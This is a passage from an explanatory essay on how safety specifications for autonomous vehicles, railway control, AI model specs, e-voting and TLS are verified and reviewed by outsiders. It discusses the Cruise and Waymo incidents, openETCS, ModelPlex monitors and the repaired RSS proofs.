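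Some assumptions can be checked while the machine is running. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving such a check from the proved model. The method uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X and differential dynamic logic, the language of the train proof.

Their example is a water tank that holds at most $m$ litres and currently contains $x$. The controller chooses a net inflow $f$ between −1 and 1 litre per second and checks the level at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. To prevent an overflow before the next check, it must keep $f$ at or below $(m-x)/\varepsilon$. The monitor is derived as follows:

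1. Engineers prove that the tank in the model never overflows.
2. They take one cycle $\alpha$ of the model, in which the controller chooses an inflow and the water level then changes. They ask whether this cycle could lead from the last reading $x$ to the new reading $x^+$, which in the logic is $\langle\alpha\rangle(x = x^+)$.
3. The prover replaces the program and its differential equation with ordinary arithmetic. If $t$ is the time since the last check, the result for the tank is in essence

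$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon} \;\wedge\; 0 \le t \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; x^+ = x + f\,t \;\wedge\; x^+ \ge 0.$$

4. Nobody can prove this formula in advance, because the new reading is not yet known. The tank's computer fills in the numbers in each cycle, and if the formula is true, the safety proof covers the new state.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and the controller checks it every two seconds. At 99 litres the inflow may be at most 0.5 litres per second, so the monitor blocks a command for 0.8 before it reaches the valve, as a Simplex guard would. The monitor also checks the sensor readings against the physical model. If the tank contains 90 litres and the inflow is 0.5, the level should be 91 litres after two seconds, so a reading of 93 does not fit the model.

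The monitor detects a deviation from the model but not its cause, which may be a stuck valve, a faulty sensor or rain falling into the tank. An alarm means that the proof no longer applies to this run, not that an overflow is certain. The system then switches to a fallback, such as closing the inlet. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback will work only if there is a limit to how far reality can depart from the model. Without such a limit, the monitor can still detect a deviation when it takes a reading, but the fallback may come too late.

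Sensors are never exact, so a monitor that required $x^+ = x + f\,t$ to hold exactly would raise constant alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors do not fully measure. Engineers must decide how much error to allow, and a large allowance can hide a small fault.

### A monitor for RSS

The researchers behind *Slow Down, Move Over* derived a ModelPlex monitor from their proved model of RSS. Let $d$ be the gap and $a_r^+$ the acceleration that the rear car's controller has just chosen. For the rear car, the main part of the monitor is

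$$\big(d \ge d_{\min} \wedge -a_{\max,\text{brake}} \le a_r^+ \le a_{\max,\text{accel}}\big) \;\vee\; \big(d \le d_{\min} \wedge (a_r^+ \le -a_{\min,\text{brake}} \vee (v_r = 0 \wedge a_r^+ = 0))\big).$$

This is the RSS rule for following another car, including the exception for stopped cars that was missing from the temporal-logic version.

The study tested the monitor in simulation with a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step after it should have started to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and braking then would have prevented the crash that followed. The study did not test a real car, and its model leaves out tyre friction because including it would make the equations of motion much harder to reason about.

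The monitor also checks the front car's acceleration, so it can detect a broken assumption about another driver. In the original example, the model assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², it slows by 1 m/s in a tenth of a second instead of 0.8. Braking at the minimum rate of 4 m/s² would then lead to a collision, but if the speed sensor is precise enough to detect the difference, the rear car can brake harder. Braking at 4.5 m/s² after the usual half second is enough to stop in time.

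Like the guards around neural networks, the monitor cannot protect against an object that the sensors miss. Suppose a lorry is standing 60 metres ahead, but the perception software overlooks it and reports that the nearest vehicle is 200 metres away and travelling at 30 m/s. The monitor raises no alarm, because the gap appears safe, each new reading matches the model's prediction from the last one, and the formula has no variable for the lorry. If the software then detects the lorry at 25 metres, the reported gap jumps from 200 metres to 25 and the monitor raises an alarm. By then it is too late, because a car travelling at 30 m/s needs more than 56 metres to stop, even when it brakes at 8 m/s².

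### Cruise, October 2023

A wrong input can also make a safety manoeuvre harmful. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles per hour, causing further serious injuries.

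Cruise's lawyers hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to investigate, and Cruise published the findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in one of the car's cameras, but the software did not recognise that she was still there.

The policy of moving out of traffic after a minor collision is reasonable. Perception failed first, because the software misjudged both the type of impact and the pedestrian's position. The specification was also at fault, since it let the car move off on the strength of that classification without first establishing that nobody was underneath. In outline, the rule was

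$$\Box(\textit{sideImpact} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\textit{pullOver}).$$

A proof that the car always obeys this rule would not have protected her. A better rule would require the car to stay stopped unless it has positive evidence that the space around and under it is clear. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after more kinds of collision.

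Exponent's account suggests that the code did what its designers intended. But Cruise did not publish its full rules for responding to a collision, so outsiders cannot check whether other misclassifications would have had the same result.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and to wait until it has finished loading or unloading. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued along the other side past the extended stop arm.

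Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. The software could classify a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction and make it drive on. The feature already existed, but the problem appeared only with software released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

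In these cases both policies were sensible, but the specification ranked them wrongly or not at all. Waymo fixed this by stopping the cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. The feature had apparently been harmless only because the old prediction software rarely classified a waiting car as obstructing a bus. A proof about the feature would have had to assume this, and someone would have had to recheck the assumption when the prediction software changed.

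Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 driving systems. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, gives higher counts from the schools, with 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so, which would have added another operating limit.

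The violations continued, and at least one later incident began differently, with a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the federal accident investigators' preliminary findings. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove on. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

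The immediate failure here was in perception, with the human assistant acting as one of the sensors. If a rule requires the car to wait while *busActive* is true, a wrong answer from the assistant makes the variable false, and the car can drive on without breaking the rule as written. Re-ranking the two policies could not have prevented this. A stricter specification could require the car to keep waiting when the assistant's answer conflicts with what its own cameras detect, but the NTSB's findings do not include what the cameras had detected or why the assistant said no.

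On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article based on the agency's filing, notes that the total is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

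Even if most violations came after the fix, it may have made them rarer. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the cars have driven for about a year since. If there were ten violations in those two months and twelve in the following year, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 80%. A fair comparison requires the dates of the incidents and the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped bus.

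The causes of the later incidents are also not yet established. They could include the original fault, wrong answers from remote assistants, or something else. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo has not published the rules its cars follow around school buses, so outsiders cannot check whether the revised ranking covers every case.

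## What an outside reviewer needs to see

If Waymo published the ranked rules its cars are meant to follow around school buses, outsiders could work out what a car should do when waiting for a bus means blocking the traffic behind it. They still could not tell whether the software follows the ranking, or whether the cars on the road run that software. The table lists what a developer can release, from least to most revealing.

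| What the developer releases | What a reviewer can then check | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| English policy | Whether the rule is sensible and covers the cases that matter | What exactly counts as obeying it |
| Formal specification | Whether the formula fits the policy, and whether rules conflict, never apply or ask the impossible | How strict the rules are in practice |
| Assumptions and parameter values | Whether the limits fit real brakes, roads and sensors | Whether the design obeys the specification under those assumptions |
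| Model and proof files | Whether the proof runs and proves the stated theorem | Whether the program matches the model |
| Source code | Whether the program does only what the model allows | Whether the developer built the product from this code |
| Build instructions and tools | Whether this code produces the file that the developer ships | Whether a given machine runs that file |
| Evidence tying the build to the machine | Whether this car or aircraft runs the reviewed program | Whether the assumptions hold on the road |
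| Operating data | How often assumptions fail, guards intervene and rules are broken | Rare events that have not happened yet or that nobody recorded |

RSS is public, but most companies that use it keep their parameters and code to themselves. In the earlier example, the same rule required a gap of 19 metres or 135 depending on the parameters, so a reviewer who knows only that a car obeys RSS knows little about how closely it follows. NASA, by contrast, published the proofs, code and default settings for DAIDALUS. But an aircraft maker can change those settings, so a reviewer of a particular aircraft would still have to ask which ones it uses.

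Waymo publishes its mileage and crash figures but not its driving rules, so outsiders can estimate how often its cars crash. They can't check how the cars would handle a situation that hasn't come up yet.

Files that a solver or prover can load are far more useful to a reviewer than a printed list of formulas, since people are bad at judging formulas by reading them. The developer should also name the exact version of each tool, because a proof that one version accepts may fail in the next.

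Checking that a machine runs software built from particular source code takes two steps. The first is a reproducible build. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler records the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so a reviewer who follows the instructions gets exactly the developer's file and can confirm this by comparing short fingerprints, called hashes. The second step is remote attestation, in which a security chip in the machine computes the hash of the software as it starts and signs the result. The reviewer also has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

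### openETCS and the idea of Open Proof

Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, made the most ambitious attempt to open up nearly all of this. It worked on the European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard behind the braking proof described earlier, which is meant to replace more than 20 national systems. The ETCS requirements are public, but they are in ordinary prose, and each manufacturer interpreted them in its own way. Hase reports in *"Open Proof" for Railway Safety Software* that no on-board unit on the market in 2010 could run on every line that was supposed to have ETCS.

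Hase, who led the project, wanted to publish the software together with the tools, the tests and the safety-case documents. His main reason was maintenance. Trains often run for more than 40 years, and their electronics need servicing for at least 20. If an operator wants another firm to repair the software, that firm has to rebuild it, prepare a new safety case and get the result authorised. Source code alone is not enough for that, and by then the company that sold the tools may no longer exist.

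The name Open Proof comes from the computer scientist David A. Wheeler. He argued that mathematicians still find errors in published proofs years later, so safety software that outsiders cannot examine is even more likely to be wrong.

Hase also worried about tampering. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can insert a back door into a program whose source code is clean. In 2009 Wheeler described a way to detect this:

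1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the file that the suspect compiler produces from its own source code.

If the two files are identical, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless someone has tampered with both compilers in the same way. The method needs the compiler's source code, so outsiders can't use it on a closed-source tool.

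His other argument was that many readers would find many bugs. He estimated that each on-board computer contained 100 to 1,000 undetected errors. He based this on general error rates for software because manufacturers kept their code secret. But he conceded that few railway operators have the expertise to work on such code themselves, so publishing it would not automatically bring the readers his argument depends on.

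### What openETCS released

Deutsche Bahn first used its buying power to seek open-source ETCS software. *openETCS* (Hase and Koulischer, 2011) describes a spring 2010 tender to fit ETCS to 121 of the company's ICE high-speed trains. Bidders had to offer a six-year software service contract, and Deutsche Bahn invited them to offer the software as open source. Alstom won and said it would license its core ETCS software under the European Union Public Licence (EUPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the source code. The contract set a deadline of 31 December 2016. Alstom still saw the safety case, the warranty and civil liability as unsolved problems.

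A separate research project ran from July 2012 to December 2015. Its partners included Alstom, Siemens, and several railways and universities. The team worked in public on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Global Railway Review reports that the project was online in under three weeks, but the legal arrangements took almost six months because the industry had never used open source.

*openETCS*, a project page of the European research programme ITEA, lists more than 40 documents, including requirements, designs, test results, a safety case for the tools and links to the source code. Anyone may reuse them under the EUPL or a Creative Commons licence that requires people to share adaptations on the same terms.

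The main model, however, was written in SCADE, a closed commercial tool that also generated the code. This was the kind of dependence Hase had wanted to avoid. Vallée and Schäfer (2015), in *Draft Assessment Report*, excluded SCADE and the integration of software and hardware from their assessment. They marked as missing several documents that the railway software standard requires, including a specification for integration tests. Their draft contains no verdict. They called the assessment independent, but each worked for a firm that was a partner in the project.

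### What the teams found in the public requirements

Writing the requirements as formal models was enough to expose many faults. *Final V&V report on the applicability of the V&V approach* (Behrens, Hungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the German firm TWT modelled five procedures, such as starting a mission and overriding the system, as networks of states and transitions. A second person compared each model with the text. TWT found 36 inconsistencies, ambiguities and gaps without formal proof, and it expected the finished model to be too large for a model checker. The five procedures came from a chapter of 25, and the other 20 may well have similar problems.

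Another team found three such faults in the rules for movement authorities. Systerel, a French company, modelled the management of radio connections in Event-B and noticed that the requirements let a train communicate with several partners but set no limit on the number of connections. Its model generated 382 proof obligations, and only 12 had to be proved with human help. The fault counts include unclear wording as well as errors, so they don't measure how many hazards the requirements contained.

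The official conformance tests were also weak. Researchers at the University of Bremen studied the ceiling speed monitor, which supervises a train's speed limit. They made many copies of a correct program, put a small fault in each, and counted how many of the faulty copies the tests caught. Hungar, Behrens and colleagues (2015), in *openETCS Final Report on Verification and Validation*, report that the official suite lacked two necessary cases and caught only 62% of the faults even after those cases were added. A new method caught nearly all of the faults with about 5,000 automatically generated tests, which is practical for software but far too many for real trains on track. These percentages depend on which faults the researchers insert, so the Bremen team used three different programs to create the faults.

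In a short trial, the team ran the project's own software on a simulated trip from Amsterdam to Utrecht and confirmed that it behaved like its model for about the first 4 kilometres. The conclusion section of the final report contains only one sentence, in which the team promises to write a conclusion later.

### Did trains use it?

Hase expected trains with EUPL-licensed software to be running from 2017, according to Fraunhofer's *Clear path for safe rail traffic through Europe*. ITEA's project leaflet *openETCS* (2014) lists "openETCS On-Board Units" for four classes of ICE among the results. But in a December 2017 press release on EuropaWire, Alstom announced that it had equipped 176 ICE trains and described the equipment as its own product, Atlas 200.

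The research software was unlikely to be used on those trains, because Hase had planned it as a laboratory reference without fail-safe hardware. The leaflet does not show whether Alstom published its core software by the 2016 deadline. There is therefore little evidence that passengers have travelled on trains running openly published ETCS code, although there is good evidence that openETCS improved people's understanding of the requirements.

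Railways are still pursuing the idea. Several operators founded OCORA to write public specifications for on-board equipment, and they state that it is not a product (*Open CCS Onboard Reference Architecture*, 2019). Deutsche Bahn, the French and Swiss railways and others support the OpenRail Association, an open-source foundation set up in 2024. But Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Open Source as the Key to Secure and High-Performance Software* (2026) describes joint open-source development as relatively uncommon in the sector.

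### Confidential audits

Developers of driverless vehicles more often show their evidence to an auditor they choose. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston, had its safety case reviewed by Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in autonomous systems. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that Edge Case spent three months examining the structure of the whole argument and a representative sample of the evidence, and comparing them with NHTSA guidance and industry standards, including ISO 26262.

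Edge Case concluded that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". This judgement of the argument and its upkeep is useful, because a neglected safety case soon stops matching the vehicle. But it does not establish that any particular driving rule is right, and a sample of the evidence can miss a piece that is wrong.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. The companies disclosed this in their Business Wire release and said he has no part in choosing projects or deciding what the reports contain. That makes direct interference less likely, but Edge Case's staff still know that a customer's chief executive helps oversee their employer. Its audit of Aurora may not meet a strict definition of independent review, which requires that reviewers not answer to the people who built the system.

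Waymo has used an auditor without this problem. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety-case and remote assistance programmes. About two months later, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Even a well-run programme makes mistakes, so one wrong answer does not show that the audit was poor. Outsiders would need the assistants' error rate, which is part of the operating data in the last row of the table, to judge whether such mistakes are rare enough.

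### Behaviour documents from AI laboratories

Developers of language models have published much more about what they want their systems to do. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both are long documents in plain English. The Model Spec ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's rules override those of a business that uses the model, and the business's rules override those of its customers. Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement and contains only a short list of absolute prohibitions.

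Neither document is a formal specification, so nobody can prove that a model obeys it. But outsiders can test the models cheaply, which they cannot do with a driverless car. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab wrote more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. On requests where the twelve models disagreed strongly, the five OpenAI models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the Model Spec as on other requests.

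Zhang and colleagues take such disagreement as a sign that the written principles conflict or leave a gap. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but anyone can repeat the test because the Model Spec is public. Deciding what counts as a violation is a harder problem. The team used language models as judges, and they often gave different verdicts on whether an answer complied. A formula such as $d > 0$ would have prevented this, but nobody knows how to write most of the Model Spec that way.

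### What vehicle regulators see

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, including Japan and the members of the European Union, a government authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the manufacturer gives the authority's technical experts a formal description of the system and its safety concept. The manufacturer keeps the confidential analysis but must let the experts inspect it, for example at its own offices. The global rules adopted in June 2026 will make the safety case central to this process.

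In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal agency approves the driving software beforehand. Some states, such as California, require a permit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts once vehicles are on the road, when it can demand documents and press for a recall. It publishes the recall reports, and outsiders learned from them why Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but they can ask it to withhold parts of a report as confidential.

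None of these rules requires a formal specification. A regulator may have access to far more than the public does, including source code, but it has limited staff. In a safety case, the manufacturer also chooses the argument and most of the evidence. Publishing at least the specification and the assumptions would let others do part of the checking.

### Escrow and zero-knowledge proofs

Some customers insist on source-code escrow, in which the vendor deposits its code with a third party that gives it to the customer if, say, the vendor goes bankrupt. Escrow addresses Hase's worry about maintenance only if the deposit includes the tools and safety-case documents, and if somebody has tried to rebuild the program from it. It provides no review in the meantime, because the third party usually just stores the files.

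Cryptography offers a way to check a program without seeing it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a drone company publishes its specification $S$, its assumptions $A$ and a hash $H$, but keeps its program $P$ secret. It then proves that it knows a program $P$, a random number $r$ and an ordinary proof $\pi$ for which

$$H = \textit{hash}(P, r) \;\wedge\; \textit{Check}(A, P, S, \pi) = \text{yes}.$$

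The first part ties the company to one program, because finding a second program with the same hash is practically impossible. The random number stops rivals from testing guesses at the program against $H$. The second part means that a proof checker accepts $\pi$ as a proof that $P$ satisfies $S$ under $A$. In the drone example, the 20-metre threshold could stay secret, and outsiders would learn only that the program has some threshold that keeps the drone out of the zone.

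To produce such a proof, the company's computer turns every step of the checker's work into equations. The reviewer's computer tests a random combination of them, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

Researchers have built working versions. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) does this for Lean, a widely used theorem prover. Within 4.5 minutes per theorem, it handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in its much larger mathematics library. The proofs it produces are short enough to fit in the margin of a page. zkPi hides only the proof, so a company would have to state the theorem without revealing the program.

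Luo and colleagues did something similar for SAT solvers in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (2022). When a solver reports that no counterexample exists, it can output a chain of small deductions as evidence. Their method convinces a reviewer that every deduction is valid while revealing only the size of the chain. They tried it on formulas from the verification of Linux device drivers and Intel cryptographic software. Neither team tested a vehicle. A proof on the scale of seL4's 200,000 lines would also be far harder for zkPi than most of the theorems it handled.

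The reviewer still has to judge $S$ and $A$, so those must be public. If the company hid the assumption that its navigation receiver is always exact, the cryptography would work and the drone could still enter the zone. The reviewer must also know that the drone runs $P$. If $P$ is the compiled program and the company stores $r$ secretly in the drone, a security chip could compute $\textit{hash}(P, r)$ from the software it has started and sign the result. The reviewer could then compare the signed hash with $H$. But the reviewer loses the chance to read the code and notice a danger that nobody thought to put in the specification.

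## What reviewers have found in published specifications

Mobileye published RSS as a paper with proofs written for people to read. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the paper included no machine-readable models. Anyone who wanted to check the proofs by machine therefore had to rebuild them first. In *Modelling and Proving Safety in Autonomous Cars Scenarios in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff (2021) did this for cars on a single lane, using the theorem prover Isabelle. They found gaps in the written proof, but the theorem turned out to be true.

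### The gaps in the RSS proof

*Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, by Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, summarises the original argument, which covers a time interval as long as the response time $\rho$. According to the argument, if the front car is ahead at the beginning and end of the interval and the rear car is braking, the cars did not collide in between, whether the front car was accelerating or braking. This conclusion is wrong in both cases, because cars in a mathematical model are only moving points and can pass through each other.

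Suppose that $\rho$ is one second and the rear car is 1 metre behind the front car. The rear car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 15 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s². After $t$ seconds the gap is

$$1 - 5t + 5t^2.$$

The gap is 1 metre both at the start and after one second, but after half a second it is −0.25 metres, so the cars have crashed. The same thing can happen when both cars brake. If the gap starts at 0.5 metres, the rear car is 3 m/s faster, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 2 m/s², the gap after $t$ seconds is $0.5 - 3t + 3t^2$ metres. It falls to −0.25 metres after half a second and then recovers.

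Another problem is that the usual formula for a braking car's position no longer holds once the car stops. A car that travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² stops after half a second, having moved half a metre. The formula, $2t - 2t^2$, puts it back at its starting point after one second, as if it had reversed. A proof therefore has to treat the time before and after each stop separately. According to Crisafulli and colleagues, the RSS paper mentions this difficulty but does not deal with it in the proof.

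The criticism of the two collision cases is a little harsh. Crisafulli and colleagues paraphrase the argument, and the RSS paper does explain why it is enough to compare the cars at the start and after both have stopped, provided that the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. It doesn't explain why a front car that brakes gently or accelerates is no more dangerous. A careful reader could work out that such a car is never further back than one that brakes as hard as possible, but a theorem prover requires that step to be explicit.

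The crashes in these examples also cannot happen to a car that has followed RSS from the start. With the braking limits used earlier, a rear car at 20 m/s must stay at least about 36 metres behind a front car at 15 m/s, even if it responds instantly, so it would never be 1 metre away.

### The repair

The original proof used $\rho$ both for a car's response time, which is a property of the car, and for the length of the proof's time steps. Crisafulli and colleagues separated the two by using steps of $\Delta t$, which can be any length shorter than $\rho$. In the first example, a half-second step would end with the gap at −0.25 metres, so a theorem about the ends of steps of every length rules out such a crash.

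Their invariant compares the braking distances of the two cars,

$$b_r = \frac{v_r^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}}, \qquad b_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}.$$

It requires the gap $g$ to stay above $\max(0,\, b_r - b_f)$, which is the safe distance for a car that responds instantly. When both cars travel at 30 m/s, this distance is 56.25 metres, while the full RSS distance is 79.1 metres.

If the gap is shorter than the RSS distance, the rear car has to brake. Let a prime mark each quantity at the end of a step. The rear car then travels at most $b_r - b_r'$ during the step. The front car travels at least $b_f - b_f'$, because it cannot brake harder than its limit. It follows that

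$$g' - (b_r' - b_f') \;\ge\; g - (b_r - b_f),$$

so the distance to spare never shrinks. If the gap is longer than the RSS distance, the rear car may accelerate, but the RSS distance already leaves room for $\rho$ seconds of acceleration and the step is shorter than that. Some cases need further arguments, for example when the front car has the longer braking distance.

According to the 2021 report, the basic proof is 400 lines long, and the proof work, including two extensions, took about three person-months. The later paper gives 700 lines for the invariant alone. A laptop can check all the proofs and regenerate the report in 55 seconds.

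The French team then extended the proof from two cars to any number. This took only about 100 more lines, so they agreed with the RSS paper that this step is easy. Adding sideways movement was much harder than they thought the paper implied, and required 64 case distinctions. One reason is that a car can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping, whereas speeds in the single-lane proof are never negative.

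They also proved that a shorter gap is safe if it is calculated from the rear car's actual acceleration instead of its maximum. With a response time of one second, a car at a steady 130 km/h could follow at 89 metres instead of 114.

A team at Carnegie Mellon University checked RSS with a different prover, KeYmaera X, and arrived at the same kind of invariant. *Slow Down, Move Over* also proves that the RSS distance is safe for cars driving towards each other, and that it is the smallest safe distance. With any shorter gap, some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. The French team's shorter gap is consistent with this result, because the proof of minimality lets the rear car accelerate as hard as it can during the response time. The Carnegie Mellon team left sideways movement for future work.

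### Distances, curves and a missing reply

Crisafulli and colleagues also calculated that RSS requires nearly 60 metres at 133 km/h with a response time of 0.1 seconds. They called it "doubtful" that RSS could handle curved roads and obstacles, given such large distances.

The objection to the distance is weak. At that speed a car covers 60 metres in 1.6 seconds, and the common advice to stay two seconds behind would require 74 metres. In the team's own later table, the distance at 130 km/h is 55 metres under RSS with a very fast response, against 72 metres under the two-second rule. The doubt about curves is more serious, because the RSS paper handles a curved lane by mapping it onto a straight one and the Isabelle proofs only cover straight lanes. But the reviewers gave no example of RSS failing on a bend, so the question is open.

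The theorem assumes perfect sensors, constant acceleration within each step, and cars that all keep to their lanes and follow the same rules. The review therefore supports the mathematics of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), but it is not evidence that RSS fits real traffic.

In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye's chief executive welcomed the important questions that RSS had raised and called them the goal of the project (Shashua, 2017). But Mobileye does not appear to have replied publicly to the Isabelle review. The latest version of the RSS paper dates from 2018, so it contains no correction.

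Other researchers seem to have missed the review as well. Six months after it appeared, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* described the existing proofs as not yet mechanised and warned that they might contain human errors. In 2024 the Event-B study called itself the first attempt, to its authors' knowledge, at formal modelling of RSS, although both machine-checked proofs were already public. RSS has no obvious equivalent of the public bug list that software projects usually keep, so an engineer can study the original proof without learning that anyone has repaired it. The French report also forbids readers to use its code without written permission, which makes the code harder for others to build on.

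### Swiss Post's voting system

Apart from RSS and the openETCS requirements, few specifications for autonomy logic have had a documented outside review. There are more such reviews in voting and secure communication, but they are useful only for comparison, because designers in those fields mainly worry about deliberate attackers, while a car's designers also have to worry about ice and bad sensor readings.

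In 2019 Swiss Post wanted to introduce an online voting system with universal verifiability, meaning anyone can check the count without learning how anybody voted. The law required it to publish the source code, which it did on 7 February. More than 3,000 people signed up for a public test that ran from 25 February to 24 March. In a statement in IPC's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019), the company described the published code as already certified.

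On 12 March, 33 days after publication, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve*, showed that a dishonest election authority could alter votes and still produce a valid-looking proof that it had not. The system shuffles the encrypted votes to hide who cast them, and each shuffling server must prove that it changed nothing. The proof relies on commitments, numbers that fix a secret value without revealing it. In a simplified form, the commitment to a value $m$ is

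$$C = g^m h^r,$$

where $r$ is random and $g$ and $h$ are public. This binds the server to $m$ only if the server does not know the number $x$ for which $h = g^x$. In Swiss Post's system, which the Spanish company Scytl developed, nothing prevented an authority from knowing it. An authority that knows $x$ can also pass off $C$ as a commitment to a different value $m'$, by choosing $r'$ so that

$$m + x r = m' + x r'.$$

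For instance, if $x = 2$, then $m = 3$ with $r = 4$ gives 11, and so does $m' = 5$ with $r' = 3$. The same commitment fits both values. The same method works in real systems, which use numbers hundreds of digits long. Two other researchers, Rolf Haenni and Thomas Haines, found the flaw independently.

Less than two weeks later the same team reported a second flaw, in the proofs that the servers decrypt votes correctly. In such a proof, the server must answer a challenge it could not have predicted when it made its claim. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* that the software calculated the challenge from a hash that left out part of the claim. A cheating server could therefore calculate the challenge first and then pick a false claim to fit it, for example to turn valid votes into nonsense.

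Swiss Post stressed that the first error did not in itself let anyone break into the system. That was true but of little comfort, because universal verifiability is supposed to expose cheating by people already inside. A later paper with a similar title, *How not to prove your election outcome* by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, attributes the failures to mistakes in implementing cryptographic components. Such mistakes can make election proofs worthless even if the mathematics of the design is correct.

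The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw in Swiss* (2019) says the first flaw did not affect the older system that four cantons were using. But SwissCommunity's *E-voting currently on hold* (2019) reports that the flaws the testers found affected both systems, and that Swiss Post withdrew the older one. Open Privacy, the research society where Lewis worked, reports that officials in New South Wales had to install an emergency patch in their own Scytl system during an election. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* reports no sign that anyone had used the flaws to manipulate earlier votes.

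This is the strongest evidence here that publication helps, because insiders and outsiders examined the same code. The certifiers had access first and missed two serious flaws that outsiders found within seven weeks. The certifiers may have caught other flaws before publication, though, and nobody outside would know about those.

### TLS 1.3

The TLS protocol protects most web traffic. Researchers had repeatedly broken earlier versions after their release, so the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standard, developed version 1.3 in public and encouraged researchers to analyse the drafts.

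In 2016 Cremers, Horvat, Scott and van der Merwe modelled the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 in Tamarin, a prover for security protocols. Tamarin can analyse any number of simultaneous connections against an attacker who can read, block and change every message. The draft met its main security goals. The team then added to the model a feature the IETF was planning, which lets users prove their identity after a connection has started. Tamarin found an attack in which a malicious server could impersonate the user to another server. The user's signature did not cover enough information to tie it to one connection, so the attacker could reuse it in another. The IETF made signatures cover more information in later drafts and published the final standard in August 2018.

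At that stage the repair only required editing a draft, whereas a year after release it would have required updating browsers and servers all over the world. A carmaker could do the equivalent by publishing its driving rules before its fleet uses them.

Even so, the many analyses of TLS 1.3 missed the Selfie attack, which Drucker and Gueron published in 2019. It affects two parties who have agreed on a secret key in advance. An attacker sends one party's messages back to it, so that party connects to itself while believing it is talking to the other. The existing proofs did not cover a party that uses the same key as both client and server.

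### WPA2 and the missing property

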